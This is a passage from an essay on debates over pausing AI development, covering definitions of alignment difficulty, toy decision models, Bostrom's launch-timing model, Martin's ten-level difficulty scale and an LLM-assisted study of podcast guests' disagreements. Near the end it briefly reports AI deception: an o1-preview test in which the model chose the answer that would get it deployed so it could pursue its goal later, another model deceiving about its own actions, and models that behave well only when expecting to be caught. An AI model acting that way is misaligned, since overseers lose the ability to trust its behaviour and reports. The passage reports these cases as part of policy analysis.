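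For now, Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If it kept the waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress, the estimated delays would be about two and four weeks. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and other parts of Amodei's plan could add more time. But someone who accepted his optimistic view of alignment would still have good reason to ask for a longer wait.

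### When the confusion is about who would pause

Making the definitions explicit doesn't help with every argument about pausing. In spring 2026, Alexander wrote a satirical dialogue, which Prophet (2026) released as a podcast episode, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. It opens with a supporter proposing that the US negotiate a bilateral pause with China that both countries could enforce. The opponent objects that the US can't pause *unilaterally*, because of China.

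Here the misunderstanding is about who would stop. The opponent is objecting to a proposal that nobody made, whether the supporter thinks alignment is merely expensive or thinks nobody has a method for it. The supporter can clear this up just by making clear that the US would stop if China did too.

Some readers thought the opponent was a straw man. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that he knew there were good objections to a bilateral pause, but complained that real debates rarely got as far as discussing them. Readers had raised several in the blog's comments, including that China might use the pause to catch up in making chips and that both governments might secretly continue AI development. One reader added that secret projects would leave alignment researchers studying old public models while the most capable systems grew increasingly different from them.

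Another reader thought that supporters had invited the misunderstanding. A book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may lead opponents to suspect that supporters would prefer a unilateral pause to none. The title implies that an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one, so beating China has no value. But it also implies that stopping in only one country wouldn't save anyone for long, which is why MIRI wants a treaty.

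Opponents who say the US can't pause unilaterally are sometimes objecting to something the other side actually proposes, though. Lifland wants the US to pause before there is a deal, partly to "signal seriousness to China", so it would at first be stopping alone. The useful questions are how long the US could safely wait for China to join, and whether waiting would make China more likely to agree.

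## Cases where the definition does not predict the strategy

Several people in this debate favor strategies that their definition of alignment difficulty would not predict. If the definition determined the strategy, everyone who thinks no alignment method exists would want a halt, and everyone who thinks safety only takes extra resources would want developers to spend them.

### No known method, but no halt

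According to Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Leike and his colleagues think nobody knows an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became. They don't conclude that development must stop, because their plan needs only a method good enough to align an AI that can do alignment research. So Leike accepts that the alignment tax is undefined for superintelligence, but plans around a finite tax for the system he wants to build first.

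*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) reconstructs the case that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made on Lex Fridman's podcast. He thinks it is fundamentally impossible to control a superintelligence, and that preventing catastrophe would require a pause until provable safety mechanisms exist. But he also thinks a global pause isn't feasible, because countries and companies have strong incentives to continue and can easily get powerful computers. He doesn't oppose a pause in principle, but he doesn't expect one to work, so we can't infer from his view of alignment that he would put his effort into a treaty.

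Yampolskiy's pause would also face Matthew Barnett's objection that it could never end, because Yampolskiy argues that no test can rule out deception.

### A payable price, but still a halt

It is harder to name someone who is confident that safety is affordable but still campaigns for a halt. Gan comes closest, but only in a model where developers can pay for safety and the best rule for all of them is still close to a pause.

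Someone could reasonably hold this combination of views, because people could still misuse an aligned system. Martin points out that misuse is a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is. Suppose the risk from misuse is 5%. If the risk from misalignment is 20%, misuse is a fifth of the total. If alignment turns out to be easy and the risk from misalignment falls to 1%, misuse is five-sixths of the total.

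Companies might also give AI systems crude goals, such as raising profits, and hand over more and more decisions to them because competitors are doing the same. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's scale, doesn't count this as an alignment failure, since the systems would be doing what their developers chose. It could happen no matter how easy alignment was. Alignment also might not prevent what Yampolskiy calls "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for a reason to live, in which people survive but lose their purpose because AI does everything better.

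Scher and colleagues use several risks of this kind to argue for their treaty, but they also think no method exists, so their argument isn't a clear counterexample.

### The other numbers in the decision

A simple calculation shows why the definition isn't enough. Suppose a government must choose between requiring developers to spend heavily on safety and enforcing a halt. Let q be the probability that a payable method exists, in which case the required spending prevents a catastrophe. If there is no such method, the spending fails. A halt costs h whatever happens, and it has a chance e of preventing the catastrophe when no method exists. If a catastrophe costs L, and we ignore the cost of the safety spending, the expected losses are

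spending: (1 − q)·L

halt: (1 − q)·(1 − e)·L + h

The halt is better when

(1 − q)·e·L > h

With L = 100, h = 5 and e = 0.5, this requires 1 − q to be above 0.1. A government should then halt if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that no payable method exists. (That figure follows from invented numbers and has nothing to do with Scher and colleagues' argument about a 10% risk of extinction.)

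The table keeps L at 100 and changes the other numbers.

| Chance that no payable method exists | Cost of a halt, h | Chance that a halt works, e | Net benefit of a halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | Halt |
| 30% | 20 | 0.5 | −5 | Required spending |
| 90% | 5 | 0.05 | −0.5 | Required spending |
| 5% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Halt |

The people in the first two rows agree completely about alignment but disagree about what the world would lose by going without more powerful AI. The third row is roughly Yampolskiy's position. The person in the last row is 95% sure that a feasible alignment method exists but thinks a halt would sacrifice so little that it is worth having as insurance.

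Belrose warns about hardware that companies would suddenly put to use after a pause. This warning is partly a claim about e, which could even be negative if a failed halt made AI more dangerous.

A halt may also prevent harm that alignment wouldn't, such as misuse. If preventing that harm is worth m, the condition becomes (1 − q)·e·L + m > h. Someone certain that alignment is affordable should then want a halt whenever m is greater than h.

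Developers may also fail to spend what is required. Suppose q is 95% but the required spending has only an 80% chance of happening. Without a halt, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%. If the halt would prevent half of these catastrophes too, its net benefit is 0.24 × 50 − 5 = 7. A person could therefore hold the cost definition, think the cost is bearable, and still want a halt because they don't trust companies to pay it.

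The formula also treats a prohibitive tax and an undefined one alike, because both lower q.

### Bostrom on how long to wait

The loss from a halt, h, depends partly on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because nearly all of these people will die of ageing or disease without superintelligence.

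Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would give them medicine that extends this to about 1,400 years. Launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

Delaying a launch can be better than launching immediately, because safety may improve in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, a low initial risk generally favours launching almost at once, and a higher risk favours a longer wait. The best delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate speed. If progress is extremely slow, people die while waiting for very little extra safety, and if it is extremely fast, a short delay is enough. Even the longest delays are usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high.

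As a simplified illustration with invented figures, suppose that 2.5% of the people now alive die each year, a safe launch gives the survivors another 1,400 years, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 14 years |
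| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

In the top row, someone who put the risk at 80% and saw hardly any progress on safety would launch immediately, which is the opposite of what the method definition seems to imply.

One objection is that this treats safety as something that people get a little more of each year. If nobody has a method, the risk might stay at 80% for decades and then drop suddenly when somebody finds one. Suppose discoveries come at a rate k per year, people would recognise the method, and it would remove the risk completely. Launching now gives an average of 0.2 × 1,400 = 280 years of life. Waiting for the discovery gives

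(1 + 1,400k) / (0.025 + k)

If k is 5% a year, that is about 947 years, even though a third of the people now alive would die before the discovery. Waiting is better whenever k is above roughly 0.5% a year, or above about 10% if the starting risk is 20%.

So even someone who shares Bostrom's focus on living people could favour an open-ended halt at the higher risk, to be lifted once a method that works is discovered. This depends on the halt holding and on people being able to recognise such a method. But the definition still matters here, because it changes what people expect to gain by waiting.

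### Martin's ten levels

Martin's scale uses degrees of difficulty instead of a choice between two definitions. It develops Olah's shorter scale by ranking difficulty according to which technique would be enough to align "transformative" AI (systems powerful enough to change the world drastically). The last column below restates the levels in terms of the alignment tax.

| Level | What would be enough | Alignment tax |
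|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without clearly bad goals | Close to zero |
| 2–3 | Careful feedback from people, or from AI that imitates their feedback | Finite |
| 4–6 | AI-assisted supervision, which at level 6 also inspects the system's internal workings | Probably finite, with a discovery cost |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn why other techniques fail | Unknown until the experiments succeed |
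| 8–9 | New theory, or a replacement for deep learning | Undefined |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible | Infinite |

Martin defines difficulty as the "degree of complexity and effort required" to make AI behave well enough to avoid the danger, but his levels mostly measure which methods work rather than how much effort they take. He thinks inspecting a system's internal workings could turn out to be technically easier than supervising it well from outside, even though it ranks higher on the scale. The levels also aren't evenly spaced, and he sees large jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8.

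The scale gives advice about where to put effort:

- If alignment is easy, more resources should go to misuse, economic disruption and relations between countries.
- In the middle of the scale, researchers should push harder on supervision and on understanding how models work, while governments make sure that the leading projects have time to use the results.
- If alignment is very hard, researchers should test the most advanced systems thoroughly, to show how bad the situation is and build support for stopping.

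The follow-up adds that at levels 1–3, developers can fix mistakes much as they fix software bugs, so incident reports and ordinary regulation are suitable if AI doesn't advance too quickly. At levels 8–10, the situation Yudkowsky fears, people may get only one chance, and years of apparent progress could be an illusion.

Nobody knows which level is right, and Martin warns that a good strategy for an easy case can be disastrous in a hard one. For example, if a company improves the feedback it uses in training, this may make the system safe if level 3 is right, but at level 6 it may make the model more useful and better behaved in tests while hiding the model's real aims. Martin thinks this explains why some researchers complain that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities". He reports Olah's suggestion that people should support techniques that others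 would not develop anyway and that would reduce the risk in at least some cases.

When Martin published the scale, he placed GPT-4 and the techniques for aligning it between levels 2 and 3. According to the 2024 follow-up, no real-world failure was known at level 4 or above, where a model behaves well only because it expects misbehavior to be caught. The follow-up did describe an Apollo Research test in which OpenAI's o1-preview was told to pursue one goal above all else and chose the answer that would get it deployed so that it could pursue the goal later. GPT-6.1 Astra's deception about its own actions might be a less artificial example, depending on why the model was deceptive.

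The levels can also provide a value for q in the decision example. Suppose someone gives levels 1–3 a 30% chance, levels 4–7 a 45% chance and levels 8–10 a 25% chance. If required spending could pay for everything up to level 7, it would have a 25% chance of failing. If it could pay only for levels 1–3, that chance would be 70%. With h = 20 and e = 0.5, a halt is better only when the chance of failure is above 40%. So this person should prefer the spending in the first case and a halt in the second, even though their view of how hard alignment is hasn't changed.

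### Where podcast guests part ways

Truong and colleagues tried to find out where disagreements about AI risk begin. They gave language models the transcripts of 463 episodes of Fridman's podcast. Two models independently reduced each guest's comments on AI to conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

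The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about human extinction with every pessimistic one. For each pair, they used the models to look for the "root divergence", the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another. The original version, from December 2025, had 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions, and 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs disagreed. The root was a claim about causes in 37% of them, a forecast in 27%, a fact in 19%, a definition in 17% and a value judgement in 1%.

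In a later version, which covers 7,477 pairs, definitions fall to 4% of the roots and value judgements rise to 11%. These large changes suggest that both figures depend heavily on the method and sample. In both versions, though, most guests seem to disagree about how the world works or what will happen, and only some of the disputes over definitions would concern alignment.

The disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, shows how much the analysis can change. Fridman interviewed them separately. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that people will make it safer along the way, as engineers did with jet engines over several decades. In the original version, their disagreement has a single root, which is about difficulty. LeCun thinks people can control AI through its design, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

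The later version finds seven disagreements between them. The three root disagreements are about how fast AI will advance, whether people could recover from a failure, and what past countermeasures show. The dispute over guaranteeing control now follows from the one about speed. On this reading, none of the three roots is directly about the difficulty of alignment, although the first two are common reasons for thinking that alignment is hard. The root disagreements between Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen are about whether the argument for extinction is testable and whether it is coherent.

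The guests as a whole often discuss difficulty, but they discuss other subjects too. The later version groups 64 chains of reasoning under whether people can engineer an AI's motives, alignment and control, and 56 under how quickly decisive capabilities could emerge. Only one of the optimistic chains in the first group relies explicitly on alignment succeeding. The most common optimistic argument in that group is that AI won't want to dominate people because it didn't evolve. None of the arguments listed there addresses the cost of alignment.

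Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and agreement between language models doesn't prove that their interpretations of the guests' views are correct. But if the analysis is roughly right, most of these disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition of alignment difficulty.

### Do people choose the definition to fit the strategy?

People may also choose a definition that suits the strategy they already prefer. An executive who wants to keep building AI has reason to describe alignment as an affordable engineering problem, and a campaigner who wants a halt has reason to say that nobody knows how to align AI.

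No evidence settles whether this happens. Truong and colleagues make no claim about why guests hold their premises, but in their later version they find that industry leaders reach optimistic conclusions more often than academics. This could be motivated reasoning, but people who think AI is safe are also probably more willing to run AI companies.

The history of particular people and organisations helps only slightly more. Yudkowsky published his list of reasons for expecting alignment to fail about three years before MIRI's draft treaty, which suggests that his view of the problem came first. Since 2023, Anthropic has become more willing to continue without strong evidence of safety. Competition has become much fiercer and researchers have learned a lot from better models, and either could explain the change.

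An experiment would better show whether people fit their view of alignment difficulty to the policy they prefer. Researchers could tell half of a group of AI experts that a verified halt would be cheap and easy to enforce, tell the other half that it would be ruinous, and then ask everyone how hard alignment is. Neither claim affects how hard alignment is, so a large difference between the two groups' answers would be good evidence that people do this.
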